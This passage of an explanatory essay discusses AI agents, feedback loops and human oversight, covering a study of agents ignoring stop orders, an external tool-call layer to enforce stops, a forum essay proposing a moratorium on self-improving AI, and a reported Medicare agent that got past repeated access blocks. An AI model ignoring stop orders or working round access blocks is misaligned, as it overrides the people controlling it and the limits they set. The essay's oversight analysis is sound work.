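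The researchers built the tasks from adversarial prompts and chose them to be difficult, so the 63% does not estimate how often agents ignore people in ordinary use. The score also combines failures to stop with failures to refuse a harmful request. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on a written instruction to stop an agent. Li and colleagues propose a separate layer of software that every tool call must pass through, so that a stop order takes effect whether or not the model follows it. They have not yet tested a complete version.

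A more radical view is that the feedback itself is dangerous. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that an AI system that cannot observe its results cannot improve itself, so a person has to improve it and has a chance to apply human judgement. The essay recommends restricting AI systems that can change their own behaviour without a training process involving people, especially those that improve themselves or train other AIs. Its author guesses that such a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer.

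The essay lists several problems with its proposal. Connecting two open-loop systems can create a closed loop, and a language model with fixed weights can still adapt using the text in its context. By that standard, an agent that reads a failed test and tries a different repair is already a closed-loop AI, so a broad ban would cover nearly every useful agent. One reader replied that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. Their engineers limit how far and how fast the controller may change anything, and the reader suggested that policymakers start from that experience.

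A feedback loop that serves an AI's own goal is not oversight, however well it works, because it reduces the effect of anything that pushes the AI away from that goal, including a person's attempt to stop it. Unless the person's order has priority, better feedback inside the AI may make it better at getting round the order.

The Medicare agent is a mild example. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got past repeated access blocks while looking for spending data. It need not have meant to defy anyone. It used each block as evidence that its last attempt had failed, and tried something else. In that sense the feedback worked well, but it changed the agent's method when the block should have ended the attempt.

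A thermostat avoids this conflict because its owner changes the set point itself by turning the dial, so the thermostat does not treat the new setting as a disturbance to correct. An order to an AI agent needs to change the agent's goal in the same way. Where the model might not comply, something outside it has to cut off its access to tools.
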